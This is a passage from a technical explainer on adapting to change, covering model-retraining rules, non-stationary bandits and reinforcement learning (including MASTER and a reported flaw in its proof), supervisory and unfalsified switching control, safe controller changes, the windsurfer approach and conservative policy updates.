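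Katz also tried rules that retrain when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the cost of retraining. They beat CUSUM in at most 6 of the 72 combinations, probably in part because they leave out the benefit a new model would bring in later periods. In the example with A = 1,000 and c = 5, retraining would not happen until the daily loss reached 1,000, which takes 200 days instead of 20, and the average cost would be 505 a day instead of 100.

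Katz describes the study as a proof of concept. He used synthetic data and chose a model simple enough for the divergence to have an exact formula. A shadow model may be harder to maintain for more complicated systems, and the correction for age requires a period known to be stable. He did not compare the rule with detectors such as ADWIN.

He also gives an example from Airbnb, his employer, using two years of data on how far ahead guests book. A change in payment policy on 26 January 2024 shifted bookings towards nearer dates. The debt rule called for retraining on 8 March, 16 weeks before the next scheduled date. It had also called for retraining in June 2023, when no visible event had occurred. Katz calculates that the excess loss over the two years was 3.33 units with the debt rule and 9.33 with retraining every six months. This is one case, and nobody outside the company can check it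 because the data are private.

All these rules assume that retraining is the right remedy. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that RCCDA and similar methods decide only when to retrain. It adds two other responses, alerting an operator and returning to an earlier version, each with its own cost. For example, if a broken sensor has raised the loss, retraining would fit the model to the faulty readings, while an alert could get the sensor repaired.

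## When a learning agent should discard old experience

An agent that has learned for a long time in a fixed environment becomes slow to change its estimates. Its estimate of an option's reward is usually an average of past results, and the nth result moves that average by only 1/n of the gap between the old average and the new result. This is sensible while the environment stays the same, but after a change, observations that no longer apply keep the estimate from adjusting quickly.

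Suppose an agent chooses between two options for 10,000 rounds. Option A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Option B pays 1 with probability 0.4 for the first 5,000 rounds and 0.8 after that. In every 20 rounds the agent tests each option once, and in the other 18 it chooses the option with the higher test average. By the time B improves, the agent has tested it 250 times. Raising B's average from 0.4 to 0.6 then requires another 250 tests, which take up the remaining 5,000 rounds.

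Ordinary regret does not register this failure. Over the whole run each option pays 6,000 on average, so an agent that always chose A would do as well as the best fixed choice. Researchers therefore use dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy for each round:

dynamic regret = sum over all rounds of (expected reward of the best policy in that round − expected reward of the policy used).

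Choosing A and then B earns 7,000, so the agent that always chose A has a dynamic regret of 1,000.

### Windows, forgetting and restarts

A sliding window limits the average to recent observations. Gradual forgetting, or discounting, keeps every observation but gives older ones less weight. A restarting agent keeps every observation at full weight until a detector signals a change, then deletes its data and starts again.

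The CUSUM test could serve as the detector if the designer knew what change to expect. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test does not need to know. It tries every point at which the record of n observations could be split, and measures how much better two averages fit than one:

GLR = k · D(average of the first k, overall average) + (n − k) · D(average of the rest, overall average),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The alarm sounds when the largest value passes a threshold such as log(n^1.5/δ), where δ limits the chance of a false alarm. With δ at 0.01, B's record typically passes the threshold 47 tests after the change, or 940 rounds.

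The table gives the approximate expected loss from following the wrong option. The tests themselves cost another 100 in every case.

| What the agent does with old tests | Nothing changes | B improves halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | 20 | 820 |
| Keeps those from the last 1,000 rounds | 55 | 135 |
| Cuts their weight by 4 per cent at each new test of the option | 55 | 120 |
| Deletes them all when the GLR test gives an alarm | 20 | 210 |

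The agent with a window switches to B about 500 rounds after B improves, when half the tests in the window are new. But it never has more than 50 tests of each option, so even in a fixed environment the worse option looks better about 2 per cent of the time. Gradual forgetting at this rate is equally noisy, and the agent switches somewhat sooner. The restarting agent loses almost nothing while the environment is fixed. But it waits for strong evidence before restarting, and then discards nearly 300 tests of A that are still valid.

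The window does well here partly because 1,000 rounds suits this problem. A window of 200 rounds would lose about 340 if nothing changed, and one of 5,000 rounds would lose about 470 if B improved. To choose the length, the designer has to know roughly how often the environment will change. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, developed a sliding-window method whose guarantee depends on knowing the total amount of change in advance, then a version that tunes its own window. According to Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, such self-tuning adds overhead and makes the regret worse than necessary.

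### Wei and Luo's black-box method

Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, wraps around an existing learning algorithm and needs no advance knowledge of changes in the environment. In each round, the base algorithm must produce an optimistic estimate that is at least as high as the best achievable reward if the environment is fixed. The average gap between these estimates and the rewards it earns must also shrink over time, typically as 1/√t after t rounds.

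The difficulty is the one that B presents in the example. If the option in use gets worse, the agent sees its reward fall. If a neglected option gets better, a confident agent may hardly notice, because it seldom tries that option. A fresh copy of the algorithm has no such confidence and tries everything. MASTER therefore starts fresh copies at random times:

1. It divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on.
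2. In each block it schedules one copy of the base algorithm for the whole block and, at random, shorter copies of many lengths. With a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√t, a block of 1,024 rounds contains on average two copies of 256 rounds, four of 64 and eight of 16, among others.
3. In each round, the shortest copy scheduled for that round chooses the action and learns from the result. The longer ones pause and resume later.
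4. When a copy finishes, Test 1 compares its average reward with the lowest optimistic estimate since the block began. A reward well above that estimate means that something has improved.
5. After every round, Test 2 checks whether the rewards since the block began have fallen too far short of the optimistic estimates, which means that something has got worse.
6. If either test fails, MASTER discards everything and starts again with a block of one round.

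Short copies can detect only large changes, but they detect them quickly. Longer copies can find smaller ones.

The regret bound uses two measures of change. L is the number of stretches during which the environment stays fixed, which is one more than the number of changes. Δ is the total amount of change, found by adding up, over all rounds, the largest shift in any policy's expected reward. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the dynamic regret over T rounds is at most

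min{√(LT), Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T}.

In the two-option example, L is 2 and Δ is 0.4, so the first expression is about 140 and the second about 440. If B's probability instead rose by 0.0001 a round for 4,000 rounds, the first would be about 6,300 and the second would stay the same. MASTER's bound is the smaller of the two in each case. No algorithm can achieve a better rate, even if it knows L and Δ. Fixed windows, fixed discounting and scheduled restarts had achieved L^(1/3) · T^(2/3) at best, even with L known, which is about 580 when L is 2.

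An operator rarely knows in advance how often customers, attackers or machines will change their behaviour, so a guarantee that doesn't require this knowledge would be valuable. Wei and Luo presented such a guarantee in the awards session of the 2021 Conference on Learning Theory, though their paper contained no experiments.

### Whether the tests can fire

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, put numbers into the thresholds. Test 2 fails only if the average shortfall is at least

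18 · (log₂ T + 1) · log(T/δ) · ρ,

where ρ, the base algorithm's own average regret, is at least 1/√T, and δ is an error probability. For a run of 100,000 rounds this comes to at least 11.5. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average shortfall can never exceed 1, and the test cannot fire. The threshold for Test 1 is three times as high.

They prove that the run must last at least 1.24 billion rounds before both thresholds can be reached. For Test 2 alone, the same formula gives a minimum of about 80 million. For a two-option problem with the settings that Wei and Luo propose, the minimum for both is 143 billion rounds, which would take about 4,500 years at one decision a second. The regret bound is also uninformative except on very long runs. With its constants and logarithms restored, it exceeds T for every run of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds, and even an agent that never earned anything would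 have a regret of at most T.

An engineer could lower the thresholds by hand, but the proof depends on them. Without working tests, MASTER only starts fresh copies of its learning algorithm on a random schedule.

Gerogiannis and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with five options and 100,000 rounds, repeated 4,000 times. MASTER never declared a change, whether the environment changed about ten times or thousands of times. Its regret was close to that of an agent that restarted at random in one round out of 20. Agents that restarted on a GLR alarm did better almost throughout. When there were ten evenly spaced changes and each shifted some options by 0.1 to 0.4, two of these agents declared 8.3 and 9.0 changes on average. In a harder problem, where the worst option overtook the best by no more than 0.05, the first of the two declared only 1.2 changes out of ten. Its regret was still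 lower than MASTER's, since missing such a small change adds little regret per round.

The published detector method sets aside some rounds for forced exploration, trying every option so that it can detect a change in any of them. Two versions without forced exploration had lower regret, which fits the theory poorly. Perhaps the base algorithms, which favour options whose value is uncertain, already tried the neglected options often enough in these problems.

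### The error in the proof, and a simpler design

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) later reported an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound, in *DARLING*, and they doubt that it can be easily repaired. MASTER uses independent random draws to decide which copies to schedule. A central step of the proof assumes that, given that a block is still running, the chance of a copy starting at a given moment is the same as in the original draw. But a block ends early when a test fails, and the tests depend on which copies were scheduled, so the fact that the block is still running carries information about the draws, and the original probability no longer applies. In October 2026, *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) went further and described the published proof as invalid.

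The bound could still be true. For problems such as the two-option example, specialised algorithms from 2019 already achieved near-optimal dynamic regret without advance knowledge, so the doubt is mainly about the extension to wider reinforcement learning. These criticisms come from one research group, which also proposes a rival method, but anyone can check the arithmetic of the thresholds.

The rival design monitors the environment directly instead of testing whether a regret bound still holds. It combines an ordinary learning algorithm, a schedule of forced exploration, and a GLR or similar detector that resets the learner when it finds a change. The agent doesn't need to explore every action. If rewards are linear in d unknown parameters, d linearly independent actions are enough, because any change in the parameters alters the average reward of at least one of them. This is the same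 as the excitation requirement in adaptive control, that the data must be able to reveal an error in any direction.

For tasks with many states, *DARLING* sets aside whole episodes for random actions and uses their data only to detect changes. Its regret guarantee assumes that changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect its samples, and that random actions reach every state with some minimum probability. These are strong conditions for a large task. Almost all the simulations violated them, but Gerogiannis and colleagues found that the method earned more reward than its competitors on all ten benchmarks when changes were abrupt. This is good evidence that the design works on small simulated tasks, although the guarantee does not explain the result.

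Such rankings may not carry over to other kinds of change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish changes in the starting state, the observations, the execution of the agent's chosen actions, the environment's response and the reward. In published benchmarks and their own grid-world experiments, no method was best under all the changes tested.

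### Keeping the part that has not changed

A full restart is wasteful when most of the environment has not changed. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* criticises an earlier algorithm for forgetting everything and for doing so on a fixed schedule. Partial, adaptive and selective restarts reduced that algorithm's dynamic regret by up to 91 per cent.

*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, November 2026) analyses sparse changes to an agent's environment. It divides the agent's life into deployments of H observations each. The environment is fixed during a deployment, and between deployments at most a fraction ε of the reward entries and a fraction ε of the transition probabilities may change. For example, a blocked corridor changes where a robot can go from one spot but leaves the rest of the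 building as it was.

For each past deployment, the agent keeps only a summary that records how often it saw each action in each state, the sum of the rewards, and how often each next state followed. It uses these summaries to choose a separate length of history for each entry in its model. For each entry, it starts with the current deployment and adds earlier ones, most recent first. After each addition, it computes a confidence interval from the pooled data, and it continues as long as all the intervals so far share at least one value.

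Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, and data from the current deployment place one reward between 0.36 and 0.88. Adding data from the previous deployment gives an interval of 0.40 to 0.76, and adding the one before that gives 0.45 to 0.75. Adding a fourth deployment gives 0.17 to 0.43. No value lies in all four intervals, so the agent uses only three deployments for this entry and takes the midpoint of the range their intervals share, 0.60. For a reward that has never changed, it might use dozens of deployments. In the two-option example, an agent with this kind of memory could discard its old tests of B and keep those of A.

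Maity and colleagues prove that with about 1/ε summaries, the long-run average gap between the agent's policy and the best one is at most of order √(ε/H), ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds when ε times the number of states is at most 2. Within that range, if changes are a hundred times rarer, the bound falls to about a tenth, but the agent stores a hundred times as many summaries.

The test used a simulated environment with 50 states and four actions, and averaged results over 50 runs. It compared the new method with starting afresh at each deployment, pooling all past data, and using a shared history of one length for the whole model. The new method had the lowest average loss by the end, while the loss from pooling rose as outdated data accumulated. Over the last 40 deployments, the new method's loss was 28.2 per cent below that of the shared history when four rewards and four sets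 of transition probabilities changed at each boundary, and 65.2 per cent below when only one of each changed. However, the shared history was at a severe disadvantage because it used the shortest history that any entry required, so one recent change could make it discard the older data for every other entry.

The agent also has to know when each deployment begins and how large ε can be, and MASTER was designed to work without this kind of advance knowledge. The proof also assumes that every action in every state keeps appearing in the data with at least some minimum probability, whatever policy the agent prefers. An agent that gathers its own data would need forced exploration to ensure this. Otherwise, it could keep relying on an old summary of an action it no longer tries.

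## Switching among controllers prepared in advance

A learning agent that discards its old experience has to collect new data before it can act well again. Engineers can shorten this delay if they know roughly which plants they may have to control. They design a controller for each plant beforehand, so the adaptive part of the system only has to choose among them. Gain scheduling works this way when a sensor identifies the plant, as the switch on the window frame did for the heated room. When no sensor identifies the plant, engineers can use supervisory control, in which a program called the supervisor infers from the plant's behaviour which controller suits it. A. Stephen Morse, a control theorist at Yale, developed the method in the 1990s. *Overcoming the limitations of adaptive control by means of logic-based switching*, by Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, is a tutorial on it.

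### Comparing models side by side

The shower lever of unknown sign needs only two candidate controllers. Suppose the lever moves once a second, and the deviation from the desired temperature follows

y(next) = y + b·u + noise,

where b is either +1 or −1. Controller A is for b = +1 and sets u = −0.5y. Controller B is for b = −1 and sets u = 0.5y. Each halves the deviation every second on the right plant and increases it by half on the wrong one. The supervisor repeats three steps:

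1. A bank of estimators, one for each model of the plant, predicts the next measurement.
2. A monitoring signal for each model adds up its squared prediction errors, usually giving older errors less weight.
3. A switching logic compares the monitoring signals and selects a controller, normally the one designed for the model with the smallest signal.

Suppose b is −1, the water is 4 degrees too hot, and controller A is in use. It sets the lever to −2. Model A predicts a deviation of 2 degrees and model B predicts 6. Ignoring the noise, the deviation becomes 6, so model A's squared error is 16 and model B's is 0. The supervisor switches to controller B, and the deviation falls to 3 and then to 1.5.

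The comparison determines both when to switch and which controller to use next. In prerouted switching, which Morse (1995) describes in *Control Using Logic-Based Switching*, the supervisor decides only when to switch, and tries the candidates in a fixed order. This requires very little knowledge of the plant. Mårtensson showed in 1985 that the existence of some stabilising controller of finite order is enough. But Fu (2014), in *Switching Adaptive Control*, calls Mårtensson's controller impractical because it searches exhaustively and causes very large overshoots. If each wrong candidate increased a deviation by 50% before the supervisor rejected it, 20 wrong candidates in a row would multiply the deviation by about 3,300. A supervisor that compares models may be able to skip all 20, because every estimator uses the same data regardless of which controller is in use.

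Switching also avoids the bad estimates that can lie between candidates. An identifier that gradually adjusts its estimate of b from +1 to −1 must pass through zero, where the modelled lever has no effect and no controller can work. In a less obvious case from Hespanha and colleagues, the possible plants lie along a curve. A conventional identifier has to search a region without gaps or dents, and any such region around this curve includes plants that no controller can stabilise.

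### Hysteresis and dwell time

A supervisor that always chose the controller with the smallest error would switch far too often. Once controller B has brought the deviation down to the level of the noise, the lever barely moves and the two models make similar predictions. If the noise is normally distributed, model A then makes the better prediction in one out of every three seconds by chance. Adding up the errors over time makes such mistakes rarer, but two nearly equal monitoring signals can still cross repeatedly, causing rapid switching that engineers call chattering.

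One remedy is hysteresis, a margin by which a rival must beat the current choice. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, switch only when

(1 + h) × smallest monitoring signal ≤ monitoring signal of the current controller's model.

Suppose the margin is 10 per cent, so h is 0.1, and the current model's signal is 1.00. A rival model at 0.95 does not trigger a switch, because 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, which is above 1.00, but one at 0.90 does, because 1.1 × 0.90 = 0.99. If the errors only accumulate, the old model's signal cannot fall below 1.00, so switching back would require the new model's signal to rise from 0.90 to at least 1.10.

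The margin therefore limits the number of switches. With m candidates and signals that only accumulate,

number of switches ≤ 1 + m + m · log G / log(1 + h),

where G is the factor by which the smallest signal has grown since the start. With two candidates and a 10 per cent margin, the supervisor can switch at most 17 times while the smallest signal doubles. If the errors of the best model die away, G stops growing and the switching must eventually stop.

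The other remedy is a dwell time, the minimum time a controller stays in place after a switch. Morse's version also allows for the time the supervisor needs to compare the models. If the dwell time is ten seconds and the comparison takes two, the supervisor reads the monitoring signals after eight seconds and can switch at ten. If it finds nothing better, it repeats the reading and comparison every two seconds.

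A dwell time is useful because switching can destabilise a plant even when each controller would stabilise it if left in place. Suppose a deviation can briefly grow after a switch before it dies away, so that t seconds later it is at most 3e^(−t) times its original size. After two seconds, it is at most 0.41 times its original size, but if the supervisor switches every half second, the bound allows it to grow 1.8-fold between switches. A dwell time of more than log 3, or about 1.1 seconds, ensures that the deviation shrinks from one switch to the next.

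However, the supervisor can't replace a bad controller until the dwell time ends. With a dwell time of five seconds, controller A would increase the initial 4-degree deviation to 30 degrees. In a nonlinear plant the result can be worse. A deviation that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square becomes infinite after one second. Hespanha and colleagues prefer hysteresis for this reason.

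### Why the loop stays stable

The stability argument requires four properties, which the lever example can illustrate.

The first is matching. If the designers prepared for the plant, at least one model must predict it well. When b is −1, model B's only errors come from the noise.

The small error gain property requires that the model behind the controller in use not predict much worse than the best model. Hysteresis ensures this. With m candidates and a hysteresis margin of h, the total squared error of the models in use is, apart from a small starting term, at most m(1 + h) times that of the best model. For two candidates and a 10 per cent margin, this factor is 2.2.

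Detectability means that nothing can go badly wrong in the plant without causing errors in the model behind the current controller. Controller A sets u = −0.5y, so model A always predicts that the deviation will halve. Whatever the true value of b,

y(next) = 0.5y + model A's error.

If model A's error stays small, the deviation must shrink to a similar size, so a deviation that keeps growing means model A's error is large.

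Finally, non-destabilisation requires that switching does not destroy detectability. The dwell-time example shows how switching could do this, because brief growth after each switch can add up even when every model in use predicts well.

Together, these properties keep the plant under control. Matching ensures that some model has small errors, and small error gain ensures that the model in use does too. Detectability and non-destabilisation then imply that the plant's deviations are also small. The supervisor doesn't have to find the true model, so persistent excitation isn't needed. A wrong model can remain in use as long as it predicts well while its own controller is running.

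### Switching promptly or switching rarely

A small margin helps achieve the small error gain property, because the supervisor then quickly abandons a model that predicts badly, but non-destabilisation is easier to achieve with a large margin. Hespanha and colleagues place this conflict "at the heart of the switching logic".

Noise makes the conflict harder to avoid. Without noise, disturbances or unmodelled dynamics, the switching stops after a finite time, but Hespanha, Liberzon and colleagues, in *Multiple model adaptive control, part 2*, note that it typically continues when there is noise. Every model then keeps making errors, and the monitoring signals would grow for ever if they never forgot old ones. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, prove that the loop can still be stable if switches are far enough apart on average, even if a few come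 close together. For hysteresis with forgetting, their guaranteed average interval works out as

average interval = half-life × log₂(1 + h) / m,

where the half-life is the time in which an old error loses half its weight. The table uses a half-life of 60 seconds. The error bound is the factor m(1 + h), again leaving out starting terms.

| Margin | Error bound, 2 candidates | Average interval, 2 candidates | Error bound, 18 candidates | Average interval, 18 candidates |
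|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 4.1 seconds | 19.8 | 0.5 seconds |
| 50% | 3 | 18 seconds | 27 | 2 seconds |
| 100% | 4 | 30 seconds | 36 | 3.3 seconds |

A larger margin lengthens the interval but weakens the error bound. A longer memory also lengthens the interval but makes the supervisor slower to detect changes in the plant. Adding candidates worsens both guarantees. These are worst-case figures, and a supervisor may do much better in practice, but they are a reason not to prepare more controllers than necessary.

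### Covering the range of plants

The designers therefore want the smallest set of controllers that covers every plant they expect. Suppose the room's heat loss could be from 100 to 400 watts per degree. Suppose also that a controller designed for one value works acceptably if the true loss is up to 20 per cent lower or 25 per cent higher. A controller designed for 125 then covers losses from 100 to 156. The next, designed for 195, covers 156 to 244, and one designed for 305 covers 244 to 381. A fourth, designed for 400, covers the rest. Placing the first three slightly closer together makes all neighbouring ranges overlap, so a plant near a boundary works with either controller.

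Anderson, Brinsmead and colleagues (2000) formalise this method in *Multiple Model Adaptive Control, Part 1*. They count a controller as satisfactory for a neighbouring plant if the closed loop's response differs from the designed response by no more than a chosen fraction. They prove that a finite set of controllers is enough if the plant varies continuously with its unknown parameters and the set of possible parameter values is closed and bounded. Their test for whether one controller can serve two plants is conservative, so using it may result in more controllers than necessary.

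Anderson and colleagues give the example of an unstable plant whose gain could be anywhere from 1 to 40. Engineers had found by trial and error that 21 controllers were enough, each designed for a gain 1.2 times the previous one. Anderson and colleagues used their method to check that this was a good solution. They acknowledge that the example does not need a finite set, because dividing one controller's gain by the plant's gain gives the right controller for every case. The method is more useful when the unknown parameters affect the plant in complicated ways.

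A flexible robot arm is one such case. Its designers do not know the mass at its tip, which may be up to 0.1 kilograms, or the exact position of a strain gauge, which may be 40 to 60 centimetres along the arm. They cannot write an explicit finite model of the bending arm in terms of these two unknowns, so a conventional adaptive controller has no formula to tune. But they can calculate a model for any particular pair of values and design a controller for it by standard methods. Hespanha and colleagues simulated a supervisor that switched among 18 such controllers while both unknowns changed. They consider the performance of supervisory control remarkably good, but they did not compare it precisely with that of conventional adaptive control.

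The number of candidates can grow quickly. If two unknown parameters each needed 21 values, a full grid would contain 441 controllers. Engineers can often reduce the computation by using one estimator to produce the predictions of many models. Where this is impossible, Hespanha and colleagues advise using supervisory control only if engineers can't find a simpler robust controller with acceptable performance. Engineers can also keep many models but use fewer controllers, by grouping the models and designing one robust controller for each group. The supervisor finds the best model in each group, then compares the groups. The 2003 paper by Hespanha and colleagues gives the same kind of limit on switching for this method, where m is now the number of groups.

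### Unfalsified control

Supervisory control evaluates a controller indirectly, by how well the model paired with it predicts the plant. Unfalsified control, which Michael Safonov and Tung-Ching Tsao introduced in 1997, needs no plant model. It uses recorded data to test whether each candidate controller would have met a performance specification, and rejects those that would not have. Jun and Safonov explain the method in *Controller Parameter Adaptation Algorithm Using Unfalsified Control Theory and Gradient Method*.

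The heated room shows how data from one controller can be used to judge another. With the window ajar, a gain of 900 and a target of 20 °C, the heater delivered 3,273 watts and the room settled at 16.4 °C. A controller with gain k would have produced the same record if its target had been

16.4 + 3,273/k.

This is the fictitious reference signal, the command that makes the candidate consistent with the data. It is 19.1 °C for a gain of 1,200 and 18.2 °C for a gain of 1,800. Suppose the specification allows the room to settle at most 2.5 degrees below target. The data then rule out the current gain of 900, which left the room 3.6 degrees short, and the gain of 1,200, which would have left it 2.7 degrees short. The gain of 1,800 is not ruled out, because its shortfall would have been 1.8 degrees. The occupant did not have to try the gains of 1,200 and 1,800 for them to be tested this way.

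A controller survives only in the sense that the data so far have not contradicted it. Jun and Safonov stress that the method gives no guarantee about future behaviour, in return for making very few assumptions about the plant. The method also needs a good initial set of controllers. If the set is too small, the data may reject every candidate, and if it is too large, the computation becomes heavy. Jun and Safonov therefore replace the fixed set with one adjustable controller. Whenever recent data violate the specification, a gradient rule changes the controller's settings until the data satisfy the specification again.

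In their simulations, the final gain depended strongly on the specification. They controlled the same plant twice, starting each time from a gain of 0.1. The gain rose to about 177 when the specification limited the accumulated error, but stopped at 2.77 when it limited the error at each moment. The adaptation rate also differed between the two runs, but a specification stricter than the operator needs can clearly push the controller to an extreme setting.

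The two approaches can be combined. Fu describes supervisors that use a known limit on the disturbances to reject any set of plants inconsistent with the data. In the lever example, if the noise can never exceed 1 degree, model A's first error of 4 degrees rules it out immediately. This speeds up the search, but if the plant may change later, the supervisor must be able to restore rejected candidates. Jun and Safonov use a limited time window, so old violations eventually stop counting.

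### Wrong controllers and missing plants

Even when the set includes the right controller, the supervisor may temporarily use a wrong one. Hespanha and colleagues simulated an electric motor whose load and electrical resistance changed abruptly. Each time, the supervisor found the correct values and the motor's speed returned to its target after a brief error.

A wrong controller can also stay in use for a long time without visible effect. While the command is constant, several models can fit the data equally well, as in Anderson's explanation of bursting. The supervisor then has no evidence against a wrong model until a disturbance or a new command moves the plant.

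The true plant may also lie outside the set. Hespanha and colleagues proved in 2003 that the system tolerates sufficiently small unmodelled dynamics, but Morse had pointed out in 1995 that the field lacked good estimates of how much a switching controller could tolerate.

Larger differences can make the comparison fail altogether. Suppose somebody replaces the shower valve with a more sensitive one, so that b is −5 instead of −1. Controller B now turns a deviation of 4 degrees into −6, then 9, then −13.5. At the first step, model B predicts a deviation of 2 degrees and is wrong by 8, while model A predicts 6 and is wrong by 12. Model B's error stays smaller at every step, so the supervisor keeps using controller B while the temperature swings grow. The switching logic compares only the ratios of the monitoring signals, not their overall size. Engineers could add an alarm for when even the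 smallest signal is too large, but that wouldn't fix the problem, because neither candidate can control this valve. Unfalsified control would reject both once the deviation exceeded its specification, leaving it with no controller to use.

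## How large a change to make and what to test first

When none of the prepared controllers suits the plant, engineers have to design a new one from a model fitted to recent data. Those data were collected while the old controller was running the plant, so a model that fits them well may still mispredict how the plant will behave under the new controller.

Anderson illustrates this with two plants, 1/(s + 1) and 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)), which differ only by an extra lag of a tenth of a second. Under a constant input without feedback, their outputs never differ by more than 8 per cent of the final value. With a feedback gain of 1, both outputs settle at half the command without overshooting. At a gain of 100, the first plant settles almost at once at 0.99 of the command, while the second overshoots to about 1.56 and oscillates before it settles. An engineer who fitted the simpler model at a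 gain of 1 and then raised the gain to 100 would have no warning of this oscillation. With one more such lag in the plant, the loop would be unstable at a gain of 100.

The opposite error is also possible. With a feedback gain of 100, the plants 1/s and 1/(s + 1) respond almost identically, although without feedback a constant input makes the first plant's output grow indefinitely and the second's level off.

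### Moving part of the way

Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson (2003), in *Safe adaptive controller changes based on reference model adjustments*, call a controller change safe if it leaves the real loop with a guaranteed stability margin. They build on work by the control theorist Glenn Vinnicombe, who showed how to measure the distance between two controllers. For constant gains k₀ and k₁ it is

distance = |k₁ − k₀| / (√(1 + k₀²) · √(1 + k₁²)).

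For other controllers, engineers calculate it at each frequency, and the largest value is called the ν-gap. The stability margin is 1 divided by the most that the loop can amplify signals entering it from outside. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1, and an unstable loop has a margin of 0. If the distance is smaller than the margin at every frequency, the new loop is also stable, and

new margin ≥ old margin − distance.

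(The theorem has a further technical condition, which constant gains of the same sign always meet.)

Anderson's second plant has a margin of 0.67 at a gain of 1. Raising the gain to 100 is a move of 0.70, which exceeds the margin, so the theorem does not guarantee stability. The loop stays stable, but its margin falls to about 0.003. A cautious rule limits each move to 0.3 times the current margin. The first move can then be 0.20, which raises the gain from 1 to about 1.5 and guarantees a margin of at least 0.47. The next move could raise the gain to about 2.2. Reaching 100 would take more than 20 such moves, and the engineer would already see the output overshoot by about 14 per cent by the time the gain reached 10.

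In practice, engineers know only the model's margin. Lecchini and colleagues therefore also require a limit on how far the real loop's behaviour can differ from the modelled loop's, expressed as a fraction of that margin. Their rule is

distance ≤ (permitted loss − model error) × model's margin.

Suppose the model's margin is 0.7, the model error is at most 0.1, and the engineer will accept a fractional loss of 0.4 in the margin. The controller may then move by up to 0.21, and the real loop keeps a margin of at least 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the model error is as large as the permitted loss, the rule allows no change.

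A redesign that is too far from the current controller can still show the engineer which direction to change it. Lecchini and colleagues set an intermediate target that blends the current loop's behaviour with the desired behaviour, and calculate the controller that achieves it on the model. They repeat this until the rule allows no further change, then collect new data and fit a new model.

The rule in the simulated example allowed the loop to lose up to 70 per cent of its margin. The full redesign broke this rule at all but low frequencies, while a partial redesign satisfied it. The published coefficients show that the full redesign would have kept the real plant stable, so the rule was over-cautious in this case, but an engineer with only the model could not have known that.

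A safe change may not be an improvement. In the later paper *A model reference approach to safe controller changes in iterative identification*, Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson (2006) derive conditions under which the real loop must move closer to the desired behaviour. One condition is that the loop's current distance from that behaviour, as calculated on the model, is larger than the model error. Otherwise, the engineer can guarantee only a better worst case.

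The method also needs a model that, like the real system, is stable under the present controller. *Closed-loop identification with an unstable or nonminimum phase controller* (Codrons, Anderson and Gevers, 2002) shows that some common ways of fitting a model do not produce a stable one when the present controller is unstable. A model that is not stable under the present controller has a margin of zero, so it cannot support any guarantee about a new controller.

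Unfalsified control, which needs no plant model, lacks this protection. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, warn that it can connect a controller that destabilises the plant.

### Windsurfing

An engineer facing an unknown plant may not know whether the desired performance is possible. Anderson and Gevers, in *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, list this among the field's three basic difficulties. The windsurfer approach deals with it by starting with an easy goal and making it gradually harder. Its name comes from the way people learn to windsurf, by mastering slow movements before fast ones. The controller's equivalent is bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which the loop follows commands. Dehghani, Lanzon and Anderson (2004), in *The Windsurfer Approach to Iterative Control and Identification Using an H∞ Algorithm*, give a version with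 explicit rules:

1. Fit a model to data from the plant while the current controller is running.
2. Choose a low bandwidth, such as a tenth of the plant's lowest resonant frequency.
3. Design a controller for that bandwidth.
4. If the design meets its specification on the model, and the real loop behaves much as the model predicts, raise the bandwidth by 10 per cent and design again.
5. If either check fails, discard the latest controller and fit a new model. If even the first controller designed from a new model fails, stop.

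They simulated a flexible robot arm, starting at a bandwidth of 0.1 radians per second. At 1.0, the design still met its specification on the model, but the mismatch between the real and modelled loops had grown to 0.470, just above its starting value of 0.468. Fitting a new model allowed them to continue to 8.2, and another allowed them to reach 11.2. Beyond that, fitting another model did not help, so the procedure stopped. The increase from 0.1 to 11.2 amounts to about 50 successive increases of 10 per cent.

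An earlier version of the method had reached a bandwidth of 12 radians per second on the same arm, 7 per cent more than the new version. But its final controller tracked commands very differently on the real arm and on the model, with a largest discrepancy of 0.57 compared with about 0.1 for the new version, so the extra bandwidth existed mainly on the model.

The point at which this procedure can go no further depends on the specification, the design method and the quality of the identification, so reaching it does not prove that no controller could do better. The approach also assumes that the plant stays the same throughout and that the engineer starts with a safe controller.

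### Small steps in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent has a similar problem. Its experience shows how good each action is in the states its current policy reaches, but a new policy may lead it to other states, where its estimates are poor.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by mixing the old policy with a candidate:

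new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × candidate.

With α at 0.1, for example, the agent follows the candidate in one decision out of ten. To choose α, they use the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the old policy's average choice in the same state. Let A be the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and ε its largest average advantage or disadvantage in any single state. They prove that

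improvement ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))],

where γ is the discount factor. The second term in the brackets is a penalty for visiting different states. It disappears as α approaches zero, so a small enough step always helps if A is positive. At α = 1, the agent replaces the old policy completely, and the penalty may outweigh the benefit.

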